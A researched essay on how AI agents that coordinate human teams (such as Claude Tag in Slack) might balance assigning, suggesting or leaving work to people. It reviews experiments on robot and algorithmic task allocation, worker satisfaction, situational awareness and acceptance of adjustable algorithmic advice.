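# How AI agents that coordinate human teams should balance directing work against preserving initiative

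## What an AI coordinator does and the three choices it faces

An AI coordinator is an AI agent that plans, allocates, schedules or follows up the work of several people. Several software companies now sell agents that do some of this inside the tools teams already use to talk and track work, such as Slack. The open question is how much such an agent should direct people and how much it should leave them to start and organise work themselves.

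Suppose a support worker posts in a team channel that checkout fails for customers who pay with a saved card. Eight engineers and the agent see the message. The agent finds in the code history that one of the engineers, Maya, changed the card module last week. It can write "Maya, please fix this by Thursday" and assign her the ticket. It can ask whether anyone wants the bug, perhaps adding that Maya knows the module. Or it can post nothing and let the engineers decide who takes it.

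### Assign, suggest, abstain

An AI coordinator can assign, suggest or abstain. When it assigns, it gives a person a task, order or deadline and expects them to follow it unless they justify not doing so. When it suggests, it proposes a task, person or deadline that people may decline without explaining why. When it abstains, it takes no part in the decision, either until somebody asks or altogether. Maya can ignore a suggestion that she fix the bug, but if the agent assigns it to her, she owes the team a reason for leaving it alone, such as that she is away on Wednesday or that the fault is in the login service.

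The wording of a message is a poor guide to whether the agent has suggested a task or assigned it. A request phrased as a suggestion, such as "Could you take a look, Maya?", is an assignment by the definition above if the agent repeats it every morning in front of the whole channel and Maya's manager reads the list of unfinished items on Friday, because she will eventually have to explain herself. A ticket in her name is a suggestion if she can hand it back with one click and without explanation.

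The agent might also fix the bug itself, which settles who does the job without assigning or suggesting it to anyone.

A coordinator can treat each of the four decisions in "who does what, how and by when" differently. It might assign the deadline, because a contract with the card company fixes it, suggest Maya as the person, and abstain on how she repairs the module. Linear, an issue tracker for software teams, already allows a similar split. Linear's *Triage Intelligence* describes a tool that proposes a team, project, assignee and labels for an issue, each of which a person accepts or declines. *Auto-apply triage suggestions* (2025) announces a change that lets a team have the tool fill in the team and assignee automatically but apply only certain labels, such as "bug", without asking. In that example, the software chooses who gets the issue, and a person still confirms most of the labels.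 Anyone can see which fields the tool filled in and change them. The team decides whether the assignee may simply hand the issue back.

### Initiative and the permission to use it

Michael Frese and Doris Fay's *Personal Initiative* (2001), a review of research in work psychology, defines personal initiative as work behaviour that is self-starting, forward-looking and persistent. Behaviour is self-starting when people set the goal themselves, without being told to and without the job plainly requiring it. It is forward-looking when they deal with problems or opportunities before they have to. Persistence matters because unrequested work runs into obstacles, including colleagues and bosses who would rather leave things as they are.

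Initiative here means starting, shaping and carrying through work that nobody assigned. In the payments channel, an engineer would show initiative by noticing that this is the third saved-card fault since spring, deciding that the module needs a rewrite, and keeping at it after the first attempt breaks something else. Fixing a bug already on the engineer's list, however well, is ordinary good work and doesn't count as initiative in this sense.

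Autonomy is permission to act on one's own initiative, and team autonomy is the extent to which a team decides for itself who does what, how and when. Initiative and autonomy can exist without each other, as when a highly autonomous team waits for orders or an engineer in a strict firm rewrites a module without asking anyone. An AI coordinator that never gives orders therefore leaves a team's autonomy intact but may still leave its members with less to start themselves.

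### Why levels of automation fit a team poorly

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of machine decision-making in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer proposes one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

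Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. This separation also suits coordinators, since an agent may collect every status update by itself and still leave people to choose who does what.

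The scale assumes one operator and one machine, so it fits a team badly. At level 6, the agent announces that Maya will get the bug unless someone objects within the hour. It is unclear whether the veto belongs to Maya, her manager, or Tom, whose release depends on the work Maya would put down. If Tom is content and Maya is not, the same message is a convenience for Tom and an order for Maya, and one level can't describe both. An instruction to one person also changes the plans of people who never received it.

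The agent also takes orders from several people. Claude Tag, the AI company Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, accepts requests from anyone in a channel, and Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* says that a reply from any team member "counts as direction". In the worked example in Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, Jordan asks for a list of what is still open before a launch. Four minutes later, Sam tells the agent to add some vendor quotes, and it does. Nobody minds the addition, but Jordan might have minded if Sam had told the agent to drop half the list.

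Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* addresses one part of this problem: "when more than one person is steering, whose permissions apply?" Anthropic gave the agent its own accounts, with access that administrators set for each channel. A member who cannot open a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it, if the channel has that access. This arrangement determines which systems the agent can reach, but not whose wishes come first when two colleagues want different things from it.

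### Claude Tag as a worked example

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced Claude Tag on 23 June. Someone writes "@Claude" with a request, and the agent breaks the task into stages, works through them using the channel's tools, and posts the result in the thread. Much of this is ordinary production work. Anthropic says its internal version creates 65% of its product team's code. Nolan's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026) attributes the same figure to Anthropic's Cat Wu, but as the share of the team's code changes that the agent approves and incorporates. Approving changes is closer to coordination than writing code is, because whoever approves a colleague's change has a say over that colleague's work.

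Teams turn Claude Tag into a coordinator by giving it standing instructions. The recipe in Anthropic's *Triage requests* closely matches the bug-report scene. After a team pastes it into a channel, anyone who posts a request can tag Claude, which checks for duplicates, answers if an answer exists, and otherwise routes the request "to the right owner" with a one-line summary. A second instruction adds a Friday post listing requests that still have no owner. Anthropic's *Track projects and chase approvals* has the agent nudge reviewers who haven't responded for two weekdays and post a daily digest of blocked work. The recipes leave it to the team to decide whether the "right owner" may decline a request.

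Anthropic's lawyers have gone somewhat further. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a channel where marketing staff post material for legal review and Claude reads it first. Claude sends problems back to the marketer with instructions for fixing them, and tags the appropriate lawyer for whatever still needs a sign-off. Turnaround fell from a day or longer to 30 minutes an item. A marketer who needs clearance before a launch can hardly ignore Claude's instructions, so they are in effect assignments, whatever their tone.

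All of this begins with a person's request or a standing instruction. The optional "ambient" behaviour in the June launch requires neither. With it on, Claude volunteers information from the channels and tools it can reach, and follows up on threads and tasks that have gone quiet. Anthropic's guidance is inconsistent about the default. Its best-practice guide says the agent answers only when tagged, unless a team has told it otherwise. *Control when Claude Tag responds* says it also replies to untagged channel messages that it thinks warrant a reply, and turns those replies off automatically in channels where it has nothing to respond to.

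Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes an update on 13 August that changed how the agent makes that judgement. Previously, a small classifier looked at each message alone and returned a yes or a no. Now Claude itself reads across the channel and chooses whether to reply briefly, start deeper work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing. Anthropic grades these choices partly on whether a person is better suited to respond, and reports that the agent became roughly 30% better at deciding when to speak.

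Saying nothing is abstention. In the other three moves, Claude contributes work of its own, and Anthropic's example shows how that can affect initiative without affecting autonomy. One engineer, Priya, posts a theory about a bug, and another, Devon, posts relevant evidence. Neither asks for anything. Claude connects the two messages, starts the investigation and brings both engineers into the thread. Nobody has lost permission to do anything, but the engineers no longer have the chance to make the connection and act on it themselves. Perhaps nobody would have done so anyway, since neither engineer in the example had a free hour.

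Owners, Admins and channel members each control part of this. According to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, an Owner of the organisation's Claude account connects the Slack workspace and decides which systems the agent can reach from which channels. An Admin can edit credentials and the list of permitted internet domains. Ordinary channel members can add to the agent's memory, schedule or cancel its recurring jobs, and remove it from the channel with a single command, unless a Slack administrator has restricted that command. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag* says they can also write standing instructions for the channel, which take priority over its memory, unless an administrator reserves that right.

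Since August, any member can switch off automatic replies for everybody. These settings control data, spending and how often the agent replies. None of the actions in Anthropic's table of roles covers which colleagues the agent may give work to, or how firmly. A team that wants such a rule has to write it in plain language in the agent's instructions.

According to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, Claude Tag was still in public beta in mid-November 2026, available only in Slack and only on business plans. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes a change since launch that loosens the separation between personal and shared accounts. Claude can now offer to use a member's own calendar or email for that member's request in a channel. Anthropic's *Release notes* list two related products: Claude Duet (October), a proactive agent for individual subscribers, and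 Claude Meetings (November), which joins a video call as a visible participant.

### Comparable tools

Microsoft uses the word "assign" to describe what its Project Manager Agent does. *Power up project management in Teams with the Project Manager Agent* (Mohapatra, 2025) announced a preview in which the agent captures and assigns tasks during meetings in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and video program. Microsoft also offers a Channel Agent, which drafts status reports, schedules meetings and manages a team's tasks.

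OpenAI's shared agents, released in April 2026, are closer to Claude Tag. A team builds one and uses it together in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* says the agents follow the team's processes and ask for approval when needed. Nolan named Salesforce's Slackbot and the start-up Viktor as rivals, and Google's Team Agent is a similar product.

Other tools would start working on the bug report themselves. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin investigates each new report immediately and suggests next steps, sometimes with a proposed fix. The project-management company Asana sells "AI Teammates", including a Bug Investigator that merges duplicate reports and rates their severity, according to Techzine's *Asana introduces AI Teammates for business workflows*. Asana's *Triggering AI Teammates* describes how people can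 assign work to an agent through a rule that gives it each new task. The agent can then schedule its own follow-ups. At the opposite extreme, an AI agent manages human staff at a shop called Andon Market.

There are three competing views on how a coordinator should handle the bug report and similar work. The first is that it should assign the work, and people should depart from the assignment only if they can give a reason. The second is that it should suggest who might do what and let the people concerned choose. The third is that it should stay out until someone asks for its help or it has earned enough trust to speak unasked.

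## The case for letting the coordinator assign work

When one team member's task can't begin until another's is done, the choice of who does the earlier task affects everyone whose work depends on it, including people who had no say in the choice. Supporters of assignment conclude that somebody should plan all the tasks together, and that an AI agent is a good candidate because it can compare far more arrangements than a person can. They add that many people would be glad to hand over scheduling, which takes effort and which they rarely enjoy.

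### A plan for three people

Suppose three engineers, Maya, Tom and Ines, must fix the saved-card bug, test the fix, refund customers who paid for failed orders, and rebuild the payments dashboard. Testing can't start until the fix is finished. Maya knows the card module and can fix the bug in two hours, while Tom or Ines would need six. Each of the other tasks takes the same time whoever does it.

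| Task | Maya | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 2 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Test the fix (after the fix) | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Refund customers | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Rebuild the dashboard | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |

If each engineer starts with the task they like best, Maya takes the dashboard because she is tired of the card module, Tom takes the fix because he wants to learn the module, and Ines takes the refunds. Ines is done after four hours, Maya after five and Tom after six. No one can begin the test until Tom is done, so the team finishes after 6 + 3 = 9 hours.

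Under a central plan, Maya does the fix and then the test, Tom does the dashboard, and Ines does the refunds. Maya needs 2 + 3 = 5 hours, Tom five, and Ines four, so the team finishes after five hours. No plan can be faster, because the dashboard alone takes five hours.

Nobody in the nine-hour version was lazy or unreasonable. Maya works five hours either way, so she can't tell from her own day that choosing the dashboard delayed the team by four hours. Tom and the customers bear the delay. This is the main argument for expecting people to give a reason before they depart from a plan. The reason also helps the coordinator adjust the plan. If Maya says she has to leave after three hours, the coordinator can give the test to Tom or Ines and work out a new finishing time.

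Three engineers could find the five-hour plan by talking for a minute, but the number of possible plans grows very fast with the number of tasks and people. Four tasks and three people allow 3⁴ = 81 allocations, ignoring the order of the work. Twenty tickets and eight engineers allow 8²⁰, which is more than a billion billion.

In *Paper Announcement* (2024), the online fashion retailer Zalando describes a similar problem in its warehouses, where four decisions are linked: which orders to process next, which stored items to use for them, which orders to pick together, and how to split the picking into tours. Companies have traditionally made these decisions separately, using simple rules such as first in, first out. In Zalando's experience, making them one after another is "far from optimal". This supports planning linked decisions together, but because it compares two ways of computing a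 plan, it is little evidence on whether people should give up making the decisions themselves.

### The MIT robot experiments

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether people want a machine to make such choices for them. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, they had 24 people assemble a Lego model with a robot and varied who assigned the tasks. The researchers expected people to be happiest with a compromise in which they chose their own tasks and left the rest to the robot.

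The model came in eight kits. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching and checking the parts and then building them, which made sixteen jobs in total. The team consisted of the participant, an experimenter who played an assistant, and a wheeled robot that could only fetch. There were two fetching stations and two building stations, each with room for one worker. The team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and complete one particular kit before starting another.

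Every participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant allocated all sixteen jobs on paper, using a list of how long each worker took to do each job. In another, participants picked only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot allocated everything. The robot decided the order of the jobs in all three.

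With two possible workers for each of eight building jobs and three for each of eight fetching jobs, there are 2⁸ × 3⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible allocations. Scheduling of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best schedule without the computing time growing extremely fast as jobs are added. The robot therefore used Tercio, an algorithm designed to find a very good schedule quickly. Tercio first minimises the busiest worker's workload, which is the largest value, over all workers *a*, of Σⱼ *A*(*a*, *j*) × *C*(*a*, *j*), where *A*(*a*, *j*) is 1 if worker *a* gets job *j* and 0 otherwise, and *C*(*a*, *j*) is the time that worker needs for it. For the three engineers, the largest workload is five hours under the central plan and nine if Tom both fixes the bug and tests the fix.

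An even workload doesn't guarantee an early finish, because workers may still have to wait for parts or a free station. Tercio therefore simulates the work to find a feasible order, then tries another allocation. In the experiment it did this 25 times and kept the best schedule.

| Who allocated the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |
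| Participant chose own jobs, robot the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |

On average, the robot's allocations cut assembly time by about 11% compared with the participants' own. Of the average total saving of 347 seconds, 285 came from faster planning and only 62 from a better plan. Participants planned with pen and paper and did each kind of planning once, so practice might have made them quicker. The result is therefore stronger evidence that machines can save people planning time than that people's plans are bad.

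Participants also liked the robot's control best. They did not rate the shared arrangement above full robot control on any question, and they were more willing to work with the robot again if it allocated everything. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another was pleased that a team leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule. But another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some participants wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it, for instance when they felt overwhelmed or bored. That is close to assignment as defined here, where people follow the plan unless they have a reason not to.

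A longer paper with the same title, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), added a second experiment in which a human co-leader replaced the robot and worked at the robot's pace. The co-leader pretended to draw up schedules on paper while Tercio did the real scheduling. Participants trusted the co-leader more than others had trusted the robot, and felt more appreciated. But the amount of control the co-leader had affected their answers to only two questions, one about satisfaction with the team's performance and one about its speed.

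So the strong wish to hand over control mostly disappeared when a person took the robot's place. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted something like this, because people expect humans, but not robots, to be able to plan. They recommended giving robots "as much autonomy as possible" in coordinating teams. But if the robot appealed to participants partly because its ability to plan surprised them, that appeal may wear off. The participants were also students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes on the task and had no reason to fear that the robot would take their jobs.

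### When people would rather choose

Other researchers have found the opposite preference. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people manufacture goods with a robot. Either a support system allocated the tasks, the system proposed an allocation that the participant could revise, or the participant decided. People preferred to decide or to be able to revise the system's plan, even though deciding for themselves took more mental effort. EAPRIL, an association for practitioner research, describes a study of 25 workers, rather than students, who also liked having authority over how they and a robot shared tasks.

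More recent work with AI systems found similar preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) analysed 287 people's choices of AI teammate and found that they favoured agents that deferred to them and complemented what they did. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a system that gave seven activities each to a person and a robot with letting people pick their own. All but two participants preferred to pick, citing a greater sense of control and a more predictable robot.

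The difficulty of the planning may explain much of the disagreement. The MIT participants had to divide sixteen jobs among three workers while keeping track of deadlines and crowded stations. In the 2026 experiment, people shared the work with one robot and made simple requests, such as asking it to finish the left figure while they did the right one. Such requests take little planning, so people gain little by giving up the choice. A fair test would keep the work the same and vary the number of workers and constraints. Until someone runs that test, the MIT result supports letting a coordinator assign work when the plan is hard to make, but gives little support for letting it tell two colleagues how to split a small job.

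A coordinator that assigns work can also take people's wishes into account. In a compromise plan for the three engineers, Maya fixes the bug and then builds her dashboard, Tom tests the fix, and Ines does the refunds. Maya finishes last, after 2 + 5 = 7 hours. Two people get the task they wanted, compared with one under the five-hour plan and three under the nine-hour plan. Granting each extra wish adds two hours, so the coordinator needs to know whether a wish is worth the delay.

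Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, faced the same trade-off. They considered a formula that weighed people's task preferences against speed, but found the weight hard to set for different people, so they capped the number of unwanted jobs the robot could give each participant. In one experiment, 18 people said whether they preferred fetching or building, and the robot then followed that preference, ignored it or assigned the opposite. Participants liked having their preference followed. They also rated the robot higher when it gave them more work.

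Another experiment, with 18 people, separately varied how much preferred work people got and how much time they spent idle, and both mattered. Gombolay and colleagues warn that giving people the tasks they like may backfire if it leaves them idle, though they add that workers with chronic fatigue might welcome the rest.

### What people stop noticing

The same 2017 paper contains the most serious objection to robot scheduling, which is that people may lose track of their team when they don't make the plan. In an experiment to test this, twenty participants each did the Lego task under only one of the three arrangements. They had three minutes to study the schedule and didn't know a test was coming. About 200 seconds into the work, an experimenter stopped them and asked what each team member was doing, had done and would do next. Researchers developed this method for pilots, who answer questions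 after their displays go blank in the middle of a simulated flight.

Gombolay and colleagues counted errors by adding the tasks a participant wrongly named to those the participant missed, so answering "building kit D" when the assistant was building kit A counted as two errors. Participants made an average of 2.13 errors about current tasks when the robot had allocated everything, compared with 0.67 when they had chosen their own jobs. They made 7.88 errors about the full list of completed tasks under robot control and 3.38 when they had allocated everything themselves. They were also less confident under robot control that they knew what was going on.

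The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had about seven people. But the direction is what one would expect, since making a plan forces people to think about everyone in it. In a doctoral thesis, Gombolay (2017) also concludes that more robot autonomy reduces people's awareness of the situation.

Losing track of colleagues' work is a particular problem when a coordinator assigns tasks. The arrangement relies on people to speak up when they have a good reason to depart from the plan, and they need to know what is happening around them to see that reason. If Ines doesn't know what Tom is doing, she won't notice that the coordinator has told her to test the fix on a server he is about to take offline, and she will start the test.

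Gombolay and colleagues recommend that people keep the main authority over allocating work if they will probably have to step in and change the allocation, or if their mistakes would have serious consequences. The robot can have that authority if interventions are rare or mistakes have minor consequences. They think shared decisions are a suitable middle ground in many settings. In their experiment, letting people choose only their own jobs was enough to keep errors about current tasks low.

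Some roboticists are trying to make robots adapt to people. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, describes a robot that steers adaptable people towards a better strategy and gives way to those who won't change. In an experiment with 51 participants, this improved performance while trust stayed high. The survey also describes a system that uses eye tracking and task behaviour to judge whether an operator's awareness is high or low, and is right 74% of the time in a simulated two-robot task. An agent in a team chat has no eye tracker, so it might instead ask people what they think their colleagues are doing, but few people would tolerate such questions for long.

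### The warehouse experiments

The MIT participants were laboratory volunteers, but *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, by Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2022), reports experiments with paid workers in warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. Pickers there walk the aisles to collect the goods on a "pick list" of about 20 items. Some lists involve heavier goods or longer walks, and workers worry about whether a human manager assigns them fairly, as Bai explains in Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*.

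Bai and colleagues randomly divided the pickers into two groups for 15 days. One group scanned a barcode and received lists from what appeared to be an algorithm, while the other received them from a person. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the 50 hourly workers in the experiment completed nearly 4,500 lists.

Workers who got their lists from the machine picked 17.9% more efficiently, or 15.6% after adjusting for differences in the workers, the time of day and the workload. They also rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference. The gains lasted beyond the first day, and results were much the same in a second group of warehouse workers. Pickers who cared most about fairness improved the most.

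The machine's lists were no better than the person's. According to Olin Blog, from the business school at Washington University in St. Louis, the human distributor secretly followed the same algorithm. The lists were also equally difficult in both groups. The experiment therefore measured the effect of workers *believing* that an algorithm had assigned their work, and gives no evidence that algorithms allocate work better. It also had no group that chose its own lists, so it can't show that assignment beats choice. Before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table.

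Workers who suspect their manager of favouritism may prefer to have a machine assign their tasks, contrary to the common assumption that they will resent it. This advantage lasts only while they believe the machine is impartial. An AI coordinator could quickly lose that trust if it kept giving one developer the unpleasant bugs because she fixes them fastest.

Equal treatment also matters a great deal in pickers' work. UCLA Anderson Review notes that in other jobs people want recognition for their individual contributions. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, likewise found that whether people see an algorithm's management decisions as fair depends on the kind of task. An engineer might be happy for software to share out routine support tickets but insulted when it decides who designs the next product.

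### Short tasks and open-ended work

The tasks in both sets of experiments were unusually well suited to assignment. They were short, everyone knew what a finished kit or a completed list looked like, and the researchers could measure output with a clock. At MIT, participants built all eight kits in a practice round, so the robot had data on how long each person needed for every job.

A software team rarely has such figures. The five-hour plan for the saved-card bug depends on the estimate that Maya can fix it in two hours. If she needs six, the team finishes after 6 + 3 = 9 hours, the same as when everyone chose for themselves, and if she needs eight, it finishes after eleven. Maya probably knows best how long the fix will take, because she remembers which parts of the module she didn't dare touch last week. The coordinator can see that she changed the code but may have to guess how much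 work is left.

Experienced people sometimes have enough of this knowledge to plan better than an algorithm. Gombolay and colleagues cite a study of aircraft carrier decks in which veteran operators used rules of thumb to produce an efficient plan quickly, and outperformed optimisation algorithms. Wherever people have information that the scheduling software lacks, a coordinator should at least ask before it assigns work. Tercio was also a specialised algorithm with accurate data, so the MIT results don't automatically transfer to a language model that reads a chat channel and infers who is free.

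The robot's body may also have mattered. Gombolay found that when a scheduling algorithm works with human experts, a physical robot leads to more appropriate trust and reliance than a computer-based system. People can judge an agent in Slack only by its messages, and they may follow it too readily or ignore it when it is right.

In open-ended work, people also discover tasks as they go. Nobody has proposed rewriting the card module yet, so no schedule for the saved-card bug includes it, and a plan that fills every hour leaves little time for anyone to see the need. Comparing finishing times can also mislead, because it leaves out what people learn. The nine-hour version took four hours longer, but Tom learned how the card module works, which will help the team the next time the module breaks while Maya is on holiday.

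## The case for suggesting and leaving the choice to people

People can get out of an assignment by giving a good reason, so a coordinator that assigns work can still learn from their objections. But people often have reasons that they can't put into words or don't want to share. Maya may have promised Tom the next card bug, or she may have slept badly all week. She may suspect that her own change caused the fault and want somebody else to look at it. She is unlikely to post any of this in a channel that eight engineers read. If she can decline a suggestion without explaining, what she knows still affects who gets the bug.

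The coordinator's suggestion also gives the team information that nobody may have looked up, such as who changed the module last week and who has a free afternoon. Supporters of suggestion therefore expect proposals that people can decline to lead to better choices than either the agent or the team would make alone. They assume that people have useful knowledge that the system lacks and use it well when they decline.

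### An experiment in Peru

Good evidence on what people know comes from OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Its legal analysts handle cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. Once the agency notifies a company of the charges, it must decide the case within nine months, or twelve with an extension, or drop it. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, hired dozens of temporary analysts, and developed an algorithm to share out the work.

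*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment with 95 of these analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers chose the cases for 39 randomly selected analysts, as they always had, and the algorithm chose them for the other 56. To give both groups similar work, the agency first had the algorithm write lists for everyone, then erased the lists of the 39 and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit.

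The algorithm also calculated suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore. The researchers separately randomised which cases displayed the dates. Dates appeared on 35% of the cases that managers assigned. In the algorithm group, 34 analysts saw dates on all their cases and 22 saw them on half.

Analysts finished about 40% of all cases by the end of the year. The algorithm's lists lowered the chance of finishing a case on time by about 5 percentage points, while a suggested date raised it by about 4, after adjusting for differences between cases and between analysts. Neither had a detectable effect on fines or companies' appeals, so careless work doesn't seem to explain the managers' advantage in speed.

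Both estimates are uncertain. When the researchers simulated reshuffling the two groups of analysts 1,000 times, about 7% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The effect of the dates may also be overstated, because analysts may have worked on dated cases first and left undated ones waiting. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that dates helped mainly when managers had chosen the cases. The estimated gain was about 5 points for those cases and close to zero for cases on the algorithm's lists, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

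Managers seem to have used knowledge the algorithm lacked about who could handle which cases. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex one, compared with 3 points when the algorithm did. Almost all of the algorithm's shortfall came from complex cases. Managers also knew from daily contact who wrote well, who understood a particular industry and who stayed reliable under time pressure, none of which was in the agency's data.

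However, the algorithm was a weak benchmark. It shuffled the cases at random within each industry and level of urgency, dealt them out evenly, and worked out which ones each analyst had time for. It did this 100 times and kept the version in which the most cases would be finished by December. It did not match difficult cases to capable people. The agency also ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts, so many lists were made without knowing who would get them. An AI coordinator that can read people's past work might do much better, and it could at least have used their years of experience, which the agency had on file.

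The experiment also doesn't compare assigning work with suggesting it. Analysts in both groups received a list drawn up for them, and the algorithm replaced a human assigner. A direct test would give two groups the same algorithmic lists and let only one group change them freely. Ferreira and Cermeño León say the results might differ if managers could override the algorithm.

The dates come closer to a test of suggestion, since they compare an optional proposal with no proposal, and the proposal helped. No group had compulsory dates, so the result doesn't show whether suggesting a date works better than imposing one. On that question, Ferreira and Cermeño León cite a 1986 field experiment by Donald Campbell and Karl Gingrich, in which people doing complex tasks performed better if they had helped set their completion targets than if someone had assigned them equally hard ones. A coordinator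 that wants the card bug fixed by Thursday might therefore do well to ask Maya whether Thursday is realistic.

### When people pick their own tasks

A team can go further and let everyone choose from the whole list of open tasks. *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection* (Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien, 2021) uses a computer simulation to test when this works. Its main comparison has 50 tasks and 50 workers, who become free one at a time in an unpredictable order. In one version, a manager gives each worker the vacant task that suits them best. In the other, workers take the task they are best at, even if somebody is already doing it. Nobody can switch later, and a second worker on a task adds nothing unless they are better at it than the first.

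The simulation deliberately leaves out the usual arguments for choice by assuming that workers are no more motivated when they choose their tasks and that the manager knows their skills as well as they do. Self-selection still outperforms assignment by the manager if workers are narrow specialists, tasks don't depend on each other, and people become free at unpredictable times. If any of these conditions fails, self-selection does better only if it improves motivation or draws on knowledge the manager lacks.

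An early decision by the manager can block a better one. Suppose Maya is the best person for the card module but is busy on another project until Wednesday, so the manager gives it to Tom on Monday. When she returns, the only task left is one she is bad at. This does little harm on a team of generalists, who do their second-best task nearly as well as their best, but specialists may be almost useless at their second-best task.

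Self-selection has the opposite weakness. People crowd into some tasks and leave others untouched. About 36% of tasks in the simulation go unclaimed. Each worker's best task is equally likely to be any of the 50, so the chance that none of the 50 workers picks a given task is (1 − 1/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The chance that exactly one does is about 0.37, so roughly a quarter of tasks have two or more people on them, with an average of 2.4 people on each of these tasks.

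Raveendran and colleagues then changed the rule so that workers chose the task where they would make the biggest difference, given what others were already doing. The new rule beat both original versions.

| How workers get tasks | Tasks nobody does | Workers doing their best task |
|---|---|---|
| Manager fills vacancies | 0% | about 50% |
| Workers pick what they do best | about 36% | 100% |
| Workers pick where they add most | about 12% | 60–77% |

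Workers in the simulation could always see which tasks others had taken, but under the simple rule they ignored this information. Showing a team a list of unclaimed work may therefore not be enough. A coordinator could point out to Maya that two people are already working on the dashboard and nobody has taken the refunds, then let her choose.

Real organisations have run into the same problem. At Valve, an American video game developer where employees choose their projects, reviewers on an employment website complain that people flock to successful projects and rarely join risky new ones. Nurses at Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation, work in teams of 10 to 15 and share out the work themselves. Few volunteered for administration, so Buurtzorg designed procedures to stop anyone from having to do too much of it. In open-source software, core developers often end up doing the work nobody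 else picked.

The simulation results support assigning work in the case of the three engineers and the saved-card bug. The engineers are all available at once, so a manager can calculate the best match of people to tasks, and if nobody claimed the fix, the test would be delayed too. Suggesting tasks looks better for a backlog of unrelated tickets that specialists pick up as they become free.

Simulations disagree about whether self-selection works better when people are scarce. Raveendran and colleagues found that it improves when workers outnumber tasks, because fewer tasks go unclaimed. *Power to the people* (2021) found that hierarchy does much better when employees have few opportunities worth pursuing, and that self-selection suits organisations with more opportunities than people. The results probably differ because the simulations treat neglected work differently. A company with more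 good ideas than staff has to drop some of them anyway, but a team can't drop refunds for customers it charged by mistake.

### Accepting a plan one can change

People may also use a coordinator's advice more if they can alter it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

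Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. The group that could adjust the forecasts also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model and it was usually more accurate than they were.

How much people could change the model's forecasts hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by ten points and 68% when they could move them by only two. A third experiment found that people were about as satisfied with a ten-point limit as with complete freedom, but those with complete freedom strayed further from the model and made larger errors.

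This supports giving people some say, but it also implies that a company could win acceptance with only token control, such as letting Maya move a deadline from Thursday to Friday but not hand back the bug. And if people's changes usually make things worse, a small amount of control may be all they should have.

A study of judges provides stronger evidence for that worry. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices.

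But neither group had much private knowledge. Participants in the forecasting experiments saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and bail judges typically decide within minutes about someone they have never met. Maya, by contrast, wrote part of the card module and knows how her week is going. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information an algorithm lacks. The right to decline therefore matters most in decisions about people's own work, and less when a colleague or manager overrules the coordinator on a hunch.

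### How a suggestion becomes an order

The main objection to suggestion is that it may not last, because colleagues can come to expect an explanation from anyone who declines.

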